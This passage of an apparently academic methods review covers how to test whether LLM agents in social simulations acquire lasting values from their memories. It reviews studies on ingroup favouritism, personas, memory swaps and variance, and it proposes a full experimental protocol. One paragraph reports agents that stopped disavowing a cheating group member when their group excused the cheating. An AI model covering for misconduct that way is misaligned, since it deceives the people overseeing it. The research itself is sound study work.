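Agents can also choose partners based on past dealings without being loyal to them. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had five GPT-5.1 agents play fifty games of Avalon, in which some players are secretly saboteurs. In the last thirty games, the two players with the best reputations got 46 percent more places on teams than the two with the worst. But a leader who picks a trusted player is trying to win, and gives up nothing for that player's sake. The agents also rarely called a saboteur "straightforward", so some reputations may have come from the random draw of roles.

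*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that an agent's past experience can change how it chooses between parties when giving to either means keeping less for itself. Eight agents built on one model belonged to two arbitrarily named groups. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave each agent separate decisions in which it could also keep points for itself, and measured favouritism as the points it gave its own group minus those it gave the other.

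When agents on GPT-4.1 mini could give without losing anything, the group name alone made them favour their own side by about 6 points, and ten rounds of shared history added almost nothing. When giving meant a loss for the giver, the effect of the name fell to 1.8 points, and the history added 3.8. On 11 of 15 OpenAI models, the history added roughly 3.5 to 8 points. A test in which agents lose nothing by favouring a friend could therefore miss the effect of shared history.

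Members of the two groups favoured different people, as Tessa and Bram do, which could mean that they shared one value and had different allies. But Chen also wrote some of the histories, and these changed how much agents favoured their own side:

| What the agent had seen | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favours itself | 9.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Everyone divides points evenly | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
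| The agent's own group favours the other | −9.0 | −5.0 | −3.2 |

Two agents on GPT-5.6 Terra could therefore differ by 18 points in how they treat their own group, only because of the text in their memories. This counts against the view that training fixes such priorities. It counts less for Claude Opus 5.5, which hardly favoured its own side even after seeing everyone else do so.

Chen attributes the favouritism to agents conforming to what they have seen their group do, rather than to an acquired identity. The decisions also used the same game as the histories, so the agents may have continued a pattern or learned what was customary. To show a difference in values, a study would need a decision unlike the game, such as whether to report a theft. The size of the history effect also depended on the wording. It disappeared for GPT-4.1 mini in plainer prose, but stayed above 2 points for nine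 stronger models in every wording.

Some of Chen's results bear on a conflict between a friend and a group. In one history, a member of the agent's own group had always been stingy to it, while a member of the other group had been generous. Agents on the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while agents on the four smallest gave more to the stingy member of their own group. In another history, a member of the agent's group cheated. On 14 of 15 models, nearly all agents paid a point to disavow the cheater in public. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share that paid fell by 56 to 81 percentage points on three models. An agent that covers for Ivo may therefore be following its neighbours' example, so the researcher should keep the neighbours' reactions the same in every version.

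Lived histories alone could also have led Chen to conclude wrongly that GPT-6 Astra's agents were incapable of taking sides. In the societies that ran live, the agents divided points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. They had done so from the start, so they only ever saw even divisions. But after a written history in which each group favoured itself, the agents favoured their own side by 5.6 points.

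## Separating lasting differences from chance and finding their cause

Two identical agents that each keep a promise 70 percent of the time will choose differently in 42 percent of trials (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42). If a researcher asks 25 such agents once, typically 17 or 18 will keep the promise and the rest will not, so the agents seem to fall into two moral camps. But if the researcher asks again, about 70 percent of those who broke the promise will keep it.

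Asking each agent ten questions is better than asking one, but it is still not enough to separate lasting differences from chance. Among 25 identical agents, at least one will almost certainly keep nine or ten promises out of ten, and there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one will keep four or fewer. A researcher who reads the memories of two such agents will probably find an event that seems to explain the difference, because a month of memories contains many events.

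An agent may also repeat an answer on one case only because it gives that answer in nearly every case. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a spine surgery department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases and one of them, the chair, made the decision. Each case was run three times. Without a persona, the chair gave the same ruling all three times in only half of the cases. For one 75-year-old man, it reached three different conclusions from the same evidence: surgery, non-surgical care and further tests. Giving the chair an autocratic persona raised full agreement to 85 percent of cases. But the autocratic chair chose to operate at once in 93 percent of runs, and three rulings drawn at random in the same proportions would all match in 81 percent of cases. An agent's consistent answers are therefore evidence of a firm view only if they match more often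 than such random rulings would.

### How much of the variation comes from history

In a test of histories, answers vary partly because the agents have different histories. The same history can also turn out differently in separate runs, for instance because the model draws a different lesson from it or the agent meets different neighbours. Sampling noise also makes answers vary between calls (single requests to the model for a choice).

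Suppose half of the agents have a history that makes them keep a promise 60 percent of the time, and the other half have one that makes them keep it 40 percent of the time. If keeping the promise scores 1 and breaking it scores 0, the variance of a single choice is 0.25. It might split up like this:

- History contributes 0.010, because each group is 0.10 away from the average of 0.50, and 0.10² is 0.010.
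- The run contributes 0.005, which means that chance events in a run typically move an agent's probability up or down by another 7 percentage points.
- The random draw in each call contributes the remaining 0.235.

If the researcher tests each history in R runs with C calls per run, the share of the variance in average scores that comes from history is

share = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.005/R + 0.235/(R × C))

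| Calls for each history | Share due to history |
|---|---|
| 1 call | 4% |
| 100 calls in one run | 58% |
| Unlimited calls in one run | 67% |
| 25 calls in each of four runs | 74% |
| 10 calls in each of ten runs | 78% |
| 1 call in each of 100 runs | 81% |

Adding runs helps more than adding calls because the same chance events affect every call in a run. Making a hundred calls in one run reduces the noise from calls to 0.00235 but doesn't reduce the 0.005 from the run, so even unlimited calls can't raise the share above two thirds. Spreading the same hundred calls over four runs cuts the run's contribution to 0.00125. The last row is the best, but simulating a hundred months for each history would take a lot of computing.

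These components are invented, and a pilot study has to estimate the real ones. Run-to-run variation can be large. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents run businesses in a simulated marketplace, 35.2 percent of the variation in scores remained among repeated runs of the same model.

Statisticians call the share for a single observation the intraclass correlation. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) applies it to repeated answers from simulated survey respondents. A value of 1 means that a persona gives the same answer every time, and 0 means that personas differ no more than repeated calls do. If r is this correlation for single runs, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives the reliability of an average over n runs as

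n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In the example, r is 0.04 for one call in one run, so the formula gives 81 percent when n is 100. That is correct for 100 separate runs, but the true figure for 100 calls in one run is 58 percent.

The meaning of an intraclass correlation depends on what a study compares. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to separate differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. A high value there means that some tasks are much harder than others, but does not show whether agents differ from each other.

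Dilemmas and their wording also add variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error. Error from items, wordings and repetitions shrinks as a researcher averages over more of them. Error from the choice of temperature, model or scoring method can't be fixed by averaging within one design. A test with twelve dilemmas in two wordings each therefore reduces the influence of any one phrase, but it would still need repeating at another temperature. The researcher should also compare agents on the same dilemmas. If one agent got easier dilemmas, a difference between dilemmas would look like a difference between agents.

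### Agents that share a town

A town of 25 agents that each answer 40 questions produces a thousand answers, but they all come from one run. If someone burned down the mill on day 3, every agent may have heard about it and become more cautious.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering students, calls this mistake pseudoreplication, which means counting observations as independent when they aren't. In its example, one run of a wireless network simulation records a million data packets but counts as only one independent replication. The guide recommends reducing each run to one number and doing the statistics on those numbers.

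The loss can be large even when agents influence each other only moderately. If any two agents in a town have a correlation of 0.2 in their scores, the average of 25 agents is only as precise as the average of

25 / (1 + 24 × 0.2) ≈ 4.3

independent agents. Putting agents with both histories in one town would cancel events that affect everyone equally, but then the cheated agents could tell the others about the fraud. It is safer to test one agent per town and to give the two histories to separate copies of the town.

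Reusing a few random seeds across runs causes a similar problem (a seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices). *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), which studies how groups of agents come to share opinions, tests 36 combinations of three models, four topics and three seeds. Combinations with the same seed share their populations and social networks, so the study does not treat them as independent replications. It also runs every combination with the agents alone. A history test could use such solo runs to measure how far agents drift apart without meeting anyone.

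Few simulations are run enough times to separate lasting differences from chance. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work, and runs its own simulated technology forum 30 times with identical settings and different seeds. Even five runs may be too few. Alisch and colleagues used ten worlds to establish that the same pairs of agents keep forming, and report that five would not have revealed it.

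### Drivers with no lasting style

In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) had 22 agents built on one model each drive a car around a simulated ring road. All the agents had the same instructions, and every half second each chose how much to change its speed. At one moment, three cars were in nearly the same situation, but two slowed by 0.1 metres per second and the third sped up by 0.5. The third driver may have been bolder than the other two, but one choice is not enough to separate a lasting difference from chance.

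To test whether some drivers really were bolder, Qi and Guan measured how much the cars' choices differed at single moments and how much their average choices differed over a stretch of driving. They attribute the differences at single moments mainly to sampling. Across seven runs, the standard deviation at single moments was 1.0 to 4.8 times the standard deviation between averages. None of the 22 cars leaned the same way, toward braking or accelerating, in all five runs they compared.

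Each driver's average contains noise, so the spread between averages overstates how much the drivers differed. If all their decisions were independent draws from one distribution, the spread between averages of eight decisions would be √8, or about 2.8, times smaller than the spread at a single moment. In a run that covered four seconds, or about eight decisions, it was 2.7 times smaller, so chance alone could explain the differences between drivers. In a run that covered 16 seconds, the two spreads were about equal, whereas chance alone would have made the spread between averages about 5.7 times smaller. Those drivers did differ consistently, but only by about a hundredth of a metre per second.

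The failure to find a stable lean across runs is less informative than it sounds. A car with no lean has a 1 in 16 chance of coming out the same way five times, so chance alone would typically produce only one or two such cars, and about a quarter of the time it would produce none. Car 7 in one run also shared no persona or memory with car 7 in the next, so nothing would make them drive in the same style. The study demonstrates well how identical agents can seem to have characters, but it doesn't test whether agents could develop real ones from their histories.

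### Influence in a network of one model

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether text creates lasting differences. The researchers placed 48 agents in a network and asked them whether medical statements were correct, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma." Over ten rounds, each agent read a summary of its neighbours' answers and could revise its own. The researchers compared how far an agent's neighbours and randomly chosen agents followed its changes of mind.

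Each agent kept its place and role across 20 statements, so Savcisens and colleagues could estimate how much of the variation in influence belonged to the agent rather than to the network, the statement or what was left over:

| Agents in the network | Share of variation due to the agent |
|---|---|
| One model, one role | 0.00% |
| One model, random role labels such as "chemist" | 0.81% |
| Several fine-tuned models, random roles | 5.75% |
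| Several fine-tuned models, matching roles | 2.95% |

Role labels on one model produced a tiny difference that was clearly above zero. Mixing in models with different weights produced a larger difference, so the method could detect larger lasting differences between agents.

The study gave text little chance to make same-model agents differ, so its results don't show that text has little effect. The agents had no memory beyond the previous round, and a label like "chemist" describes no priorities. All the runs with one model and one role began in complete agreement, as did 65 percent of those with random roles, so the agents had little room to influence one another. The statements also concerned matters of fact, not values. The analysis is still a good model for a test of values. Although the study has 122,880 rows of data on individual agents, the analysis treats the numbers of statements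 (20) and networks (32) as the limit on the precision of its comparisons between conditions.

### Moving and deleting memories

Once a difference has persisted across repeated runs, the next step is to find its cause. An agent may keep its promises because of its history, but its persona, job or neighbours could also be the reason.

Swapping memories between agents separates the effect of the memories from that of the persona, the name and the place in town. If the choices move with the memories, the text in the memories caused at least part of the difference. Alisch and colleagues swapped memories in saved copies outside the running world, so the measurement could not disturb it. They also restarted a live world after swapping two agents' memories and recent conversations, and each agent behaved like its donor from its next turn on.

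However, a memory can carry the donor's persona with it, because the donor chooses what to store and how to word it. To avoid this, the researcher can take memories from two agents with the same persona but different histories, and put each into agents that share another persona. Any difference between the recipients then can't come from the donors' personas. One group of agents should also be restarted with its own memory, in case the interruption itself changes anything.

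A swap moves a whole month of memories, whereas deleting only the promise to the miller and testing again rules out the rest of the month as the cause. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) shows that a deletion like this can change one behavior without affecting others. Its agents spent 30 hours in a game world and wrote down what they learned. One goal was to build towers, but the world had only enough blocks for two. Almost all the agents discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced more blocks. After the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals did not change.

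A researcher can find a technique for making blocks in a file more easily than a priority. An agent that lost money by keeping a promise may have stored a dozen reflections about looking after itself, some of which may not mention the promise. In a design like Smallville's, the researcher can use the references stored with each reflection to find the reflections that came from the episode and delete them too.

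Deletion also shortens the memory, which could by itself change the agent's choices. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) controls for this by splitting each task into three copies at the same point. One copy keeps its memory, one gets a blank memory, and one gets a memory of matched length from a different task. Average success fell by 14.1 percentage points with the blank memory and by 11.5 with the memory from a different task, so text of the right length did not make up for the missing content. In the promise test, the deleted episode should be replaced with a neutral one of the same length.

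### Changing the words, the owner and the persona

Rewording a history while keeping its events the same rules out the original wording as the explanation for any difference that remains. Bai and colleagues wrote their personas' rules in two versions and tested the second on ten cases. The autocratic persona raised the rate of immediate surgery by 50 percentage points with the new wording and 37 with the old. An avoidant persona lowered it by 50 points with the new wording and 57 with the old. Both effects kept their direction, but their sizes are uncertain because each case had only one run with the new wording.

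Rewording a text can also show that its effect depended mostly on a few words. In Wang, Lester and Srivastava's *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), one persona "prefers learning through conversation and discussion", and agents with this persona tended to talk more than others in three games. When the researchers rewrote it without the words "conversation" and "discussion", a measure of how consistently the persona affected behaviour across the games fell from 0.22 to 0.01. For another persona, it fell from 0.86 to 0.37. The rewritten text was full of phrases like "dialogic sense-making", so it may simply have been harder to act on. But the result suggests that a history about keeping a "promise" might affect an agent's choice in a dilemma about a "promise" partly because both use that word. To test this, one version of the history should avoid the word and have the agent tell Oren that it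 will come to the mill, and then go.

Bai and colleagues tested something similar by describing only the chair's character, without mentioning surgery, tests or the patient's family. The autocratic persona kept 57 percent of its effect on immediate surgery, and the avoidant persona kept 76 percent. Other behaviour, such as leaving the decision to the family, disappeared. A history may likewise change how cautious an agent is without producing every act that an explicit instruction would.

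An experiment can attribute the same history to a neighbour instead of the agent, as La Cava and Tagarelli did with good deeds. If the agent's own history has an extra effect, the tone, topic and general information in the text can't explain it. If a neighbour's kept promises affect the agent as much as its own, the gap might still be a difference in values, since people also learn what matters from other people's lives. But it might equally come from mood or from a belief that keeping promises is rewarded.

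A control without personas shows whether the history needs a persona to have an effect. It may, because selfish and prosocial followers in Liao and colleagues' valley responded differently to the same elder. If agents without personas show the same gap between histories, the persona didn't create it. A further control without a history shows which group's behavior changed. Bai and colleagues' results illustrate the use of such a baseline, in their case one without a persona. Their chair operated at once in 93 percent of runs when autocratic and 2 percent when avoidant, a gap that one persona alone could have produced. The chair without a persona did so in 57 percent of runs, so both personas had an effect.

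They also generated the medical reports once and replayed them word for word in all 360 runs, so the evidence was the same in each. But they changed the prompts of both the chair and the chair's deputy, so the effects can't be attributed to the chair's prompt alone. A test of how an agent's history affects it should change only that agent's memory and replay its neighbours' messages wherever the design allows.

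### When the story matters more than the persona

All the agents in a town share its story, so the story alone can't explain why two of them differ, but it can still determine whether a difference appears. Wang and colleagues built three games with the same structure and different stories: a disease outbreak on an island, a fault in a company's computers and a diamond theft in a mansion. In each game, an agent went through four stages and chose at every turn whether to read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move. They ran 1,890 sessions, using ten personas on three models.

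The agents talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the crime story. For these three kinds of action, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did. A program trained to recognise the ten personas from behaviour in one game identified them in another 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Within a single story, however, success rates could range from 0 to 100 percent depending on the persona.

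The exact ratio depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose. The personas described learning styles rather than values, and whether to read a document or talk to a witness is hardly a moral choice. Still, the results are a strong reason to test agents outside their own town as well as in it, because a difference between two millers might disappear when neither works as a miller.

Testing agents outside the simulation's story rules out local habits and roles as explanations for their differences. A researcher can take a saved agent, with its memory, and ask what it would do on a research ship or a film set. Replacing a few words isn't enough. When Wang and colleagues gave the actions meaningless names such as "ACTION_ALPHA" in 21 sessions, the stories' effects did not weaken, so the story as a whole seems to matter more than the names of the actions.

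### Making a null result mean something

If the two histories produce no visible difference, they may have had no effect, or the test may have missed it. A positive control helps to tell which. The researcher deliberately gives some agents opposite values, for instance "you keep your word even when others suffer for it" and "you relieve suffering even when it means breaking your word". If these agents still make the same choices in the dilemmas, the test can't show that histories do nothing. This is quite possible, because many of Atif and colleagues' agents never expressed the values in their personas.

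A control that is too strong is not very informative either. Alisch and colleagues' authoritarian agent scored about 14 standard deviations away from the other agents on the personality tests. Detecting it shows that the tests can pick up a very large difference, but not that they could detect the effect of a single broken promise.

The researcher can make a weaker control by mixing answers. If agents with opposite assigned values differ by 80 percentage points, replacing one in eight answers in one group with answers from one of these agents, and one in eight in the other group with answers from the opposite agent, creates a 10-point gap. The analysis should find that gap with the planned number of runs.

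Ten points could also be the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest difference the researcher would care about. The choice depends on what is at stake. If ten more decisions in a hundred turn out differently, that might not matter for borrowed tools but would matter for medical care. In Shaw and colleagues' moral dilemmas, irrelevant stories, such as one about a picnic, moved choices in ambiguous scenarios by at least ten points on average. This is a practical reason to use the same limit for moral dilemmas, since a smaller effect of history would be weaker than that of an irrelevant story.

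With this limit, a result counts as null only if the whole 95 percent interval for the gap lies between −10 and +10 points. A lack of statistical significance isn't enough. Bai and colleagues also tried a consultative persona, which changed the rate of immediate surgery by −5 points, with an interval from −20 to +12. That interval includes both no effect and quite a large one. In two smaller follow-ups, with another model and with other wording, the changes were −10 and −20 points.

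### A complete test

The following protocol tests whether a history of costly or rewarded promises changes how an agent ranks keeping its word against relieving suffering.

1. Before the main runs, write down the main measure (the share of cases in which the agent keeps its word), the smallest effect of interest (10 points), the number of runs and the comparison that will decide the result.
2. Select twelve dilemmas that pass the pilot and are set outside the town's story, and four more set inside it. Write each in two wordings and present the options in both orders.
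3. Run the positive control, including the diluted version with a gap of 10 points. If the analysis misses it, improve the dilemmas or add runs before going on.
4. Run 30 towns from the same starting conditions with different seeds, and choose the same agent in each. After twenty days, save the whole town.
5. Make five copies of each town. In two, add the matched promise histories to the agent's memory, with several episodes each. In two more, add the same histories with a neighbour as the one who made the promises. In the last, add neutral events of the same length. Use one wording of the histories in 15 towns and another in the rest, and balance the order of gains and losses.
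6. Run every copy for five more days with the memory system working as usual. Then save the agent and put each question to a fresh copy of it. Let the town run for another ten days and test again.
7. Turn each agent's answers to the twelve outside dilemmas into one score. Subtract the scores within each town, and analyse the 30 differences. Check that the result doesn't depend on one or two dilemmas by leaving out each in turn.
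8. If there is a gap, replace the promise episodes and the reflections based on them with neutral text, and test again. Then put the original memories into agents with a different persona and into agents with none.
9. Before drawing conclusions about high-stakes choices, repeat the comparison with the ladder of costly probes. For conflicts over friends, compare loyalty premiums.

The twelve outside dilemmas take 48 calls per agent in step 6. With the run and call components from the earlier example, 30 towns would give a 95 percent interval of about 5 points on either side of the estimated gap. It could be narrower because the copies of a town share their first twenty days, or wider if the effect of the histories varies a lot between towns.

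| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The dilemmas miss the positive control | The test can't detect a difference in values, so it says nothing about histories |
| The interval for the gap lies between −10 and +10 points and includes zero | These histories have no effect of the size that matters, for this model and memory system |
| The interval includes zero but extends beyond 10 points in either direction | The test is undecided and needs more runs |
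| The interval excludes zero but stays within 10 points | The histories have a real effect that is too small to matter by the chosen standard |
| There is a gap of more than 10 points, but only in dilemmas set in the town | The agents probably differ in a local habit, role or attitude |
| The gap appears in only one wording of the histories | Particular words probably caused it |
| A neighbour's promises produce the same gap | The text matters, but the agent's own part in the events doesn't |
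| The gap is gone ten days later | The histories had a temporary effect, or the software stopped retrieving them |
| The gap remains after deletion of the episodes and their reflections | Traces of the episodes elsewhere in memory, or later events that they set off, sustain it |
| The gap appears only with one persona | History and persona produce it together |
| The gap lasts, holds across outside dilemmas and wordings, moves with the memories and shrinks after deletion | The histories caused a difference in values |
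| That gap also appears in the costly probes | The difference in values extends to high-stakes choices |
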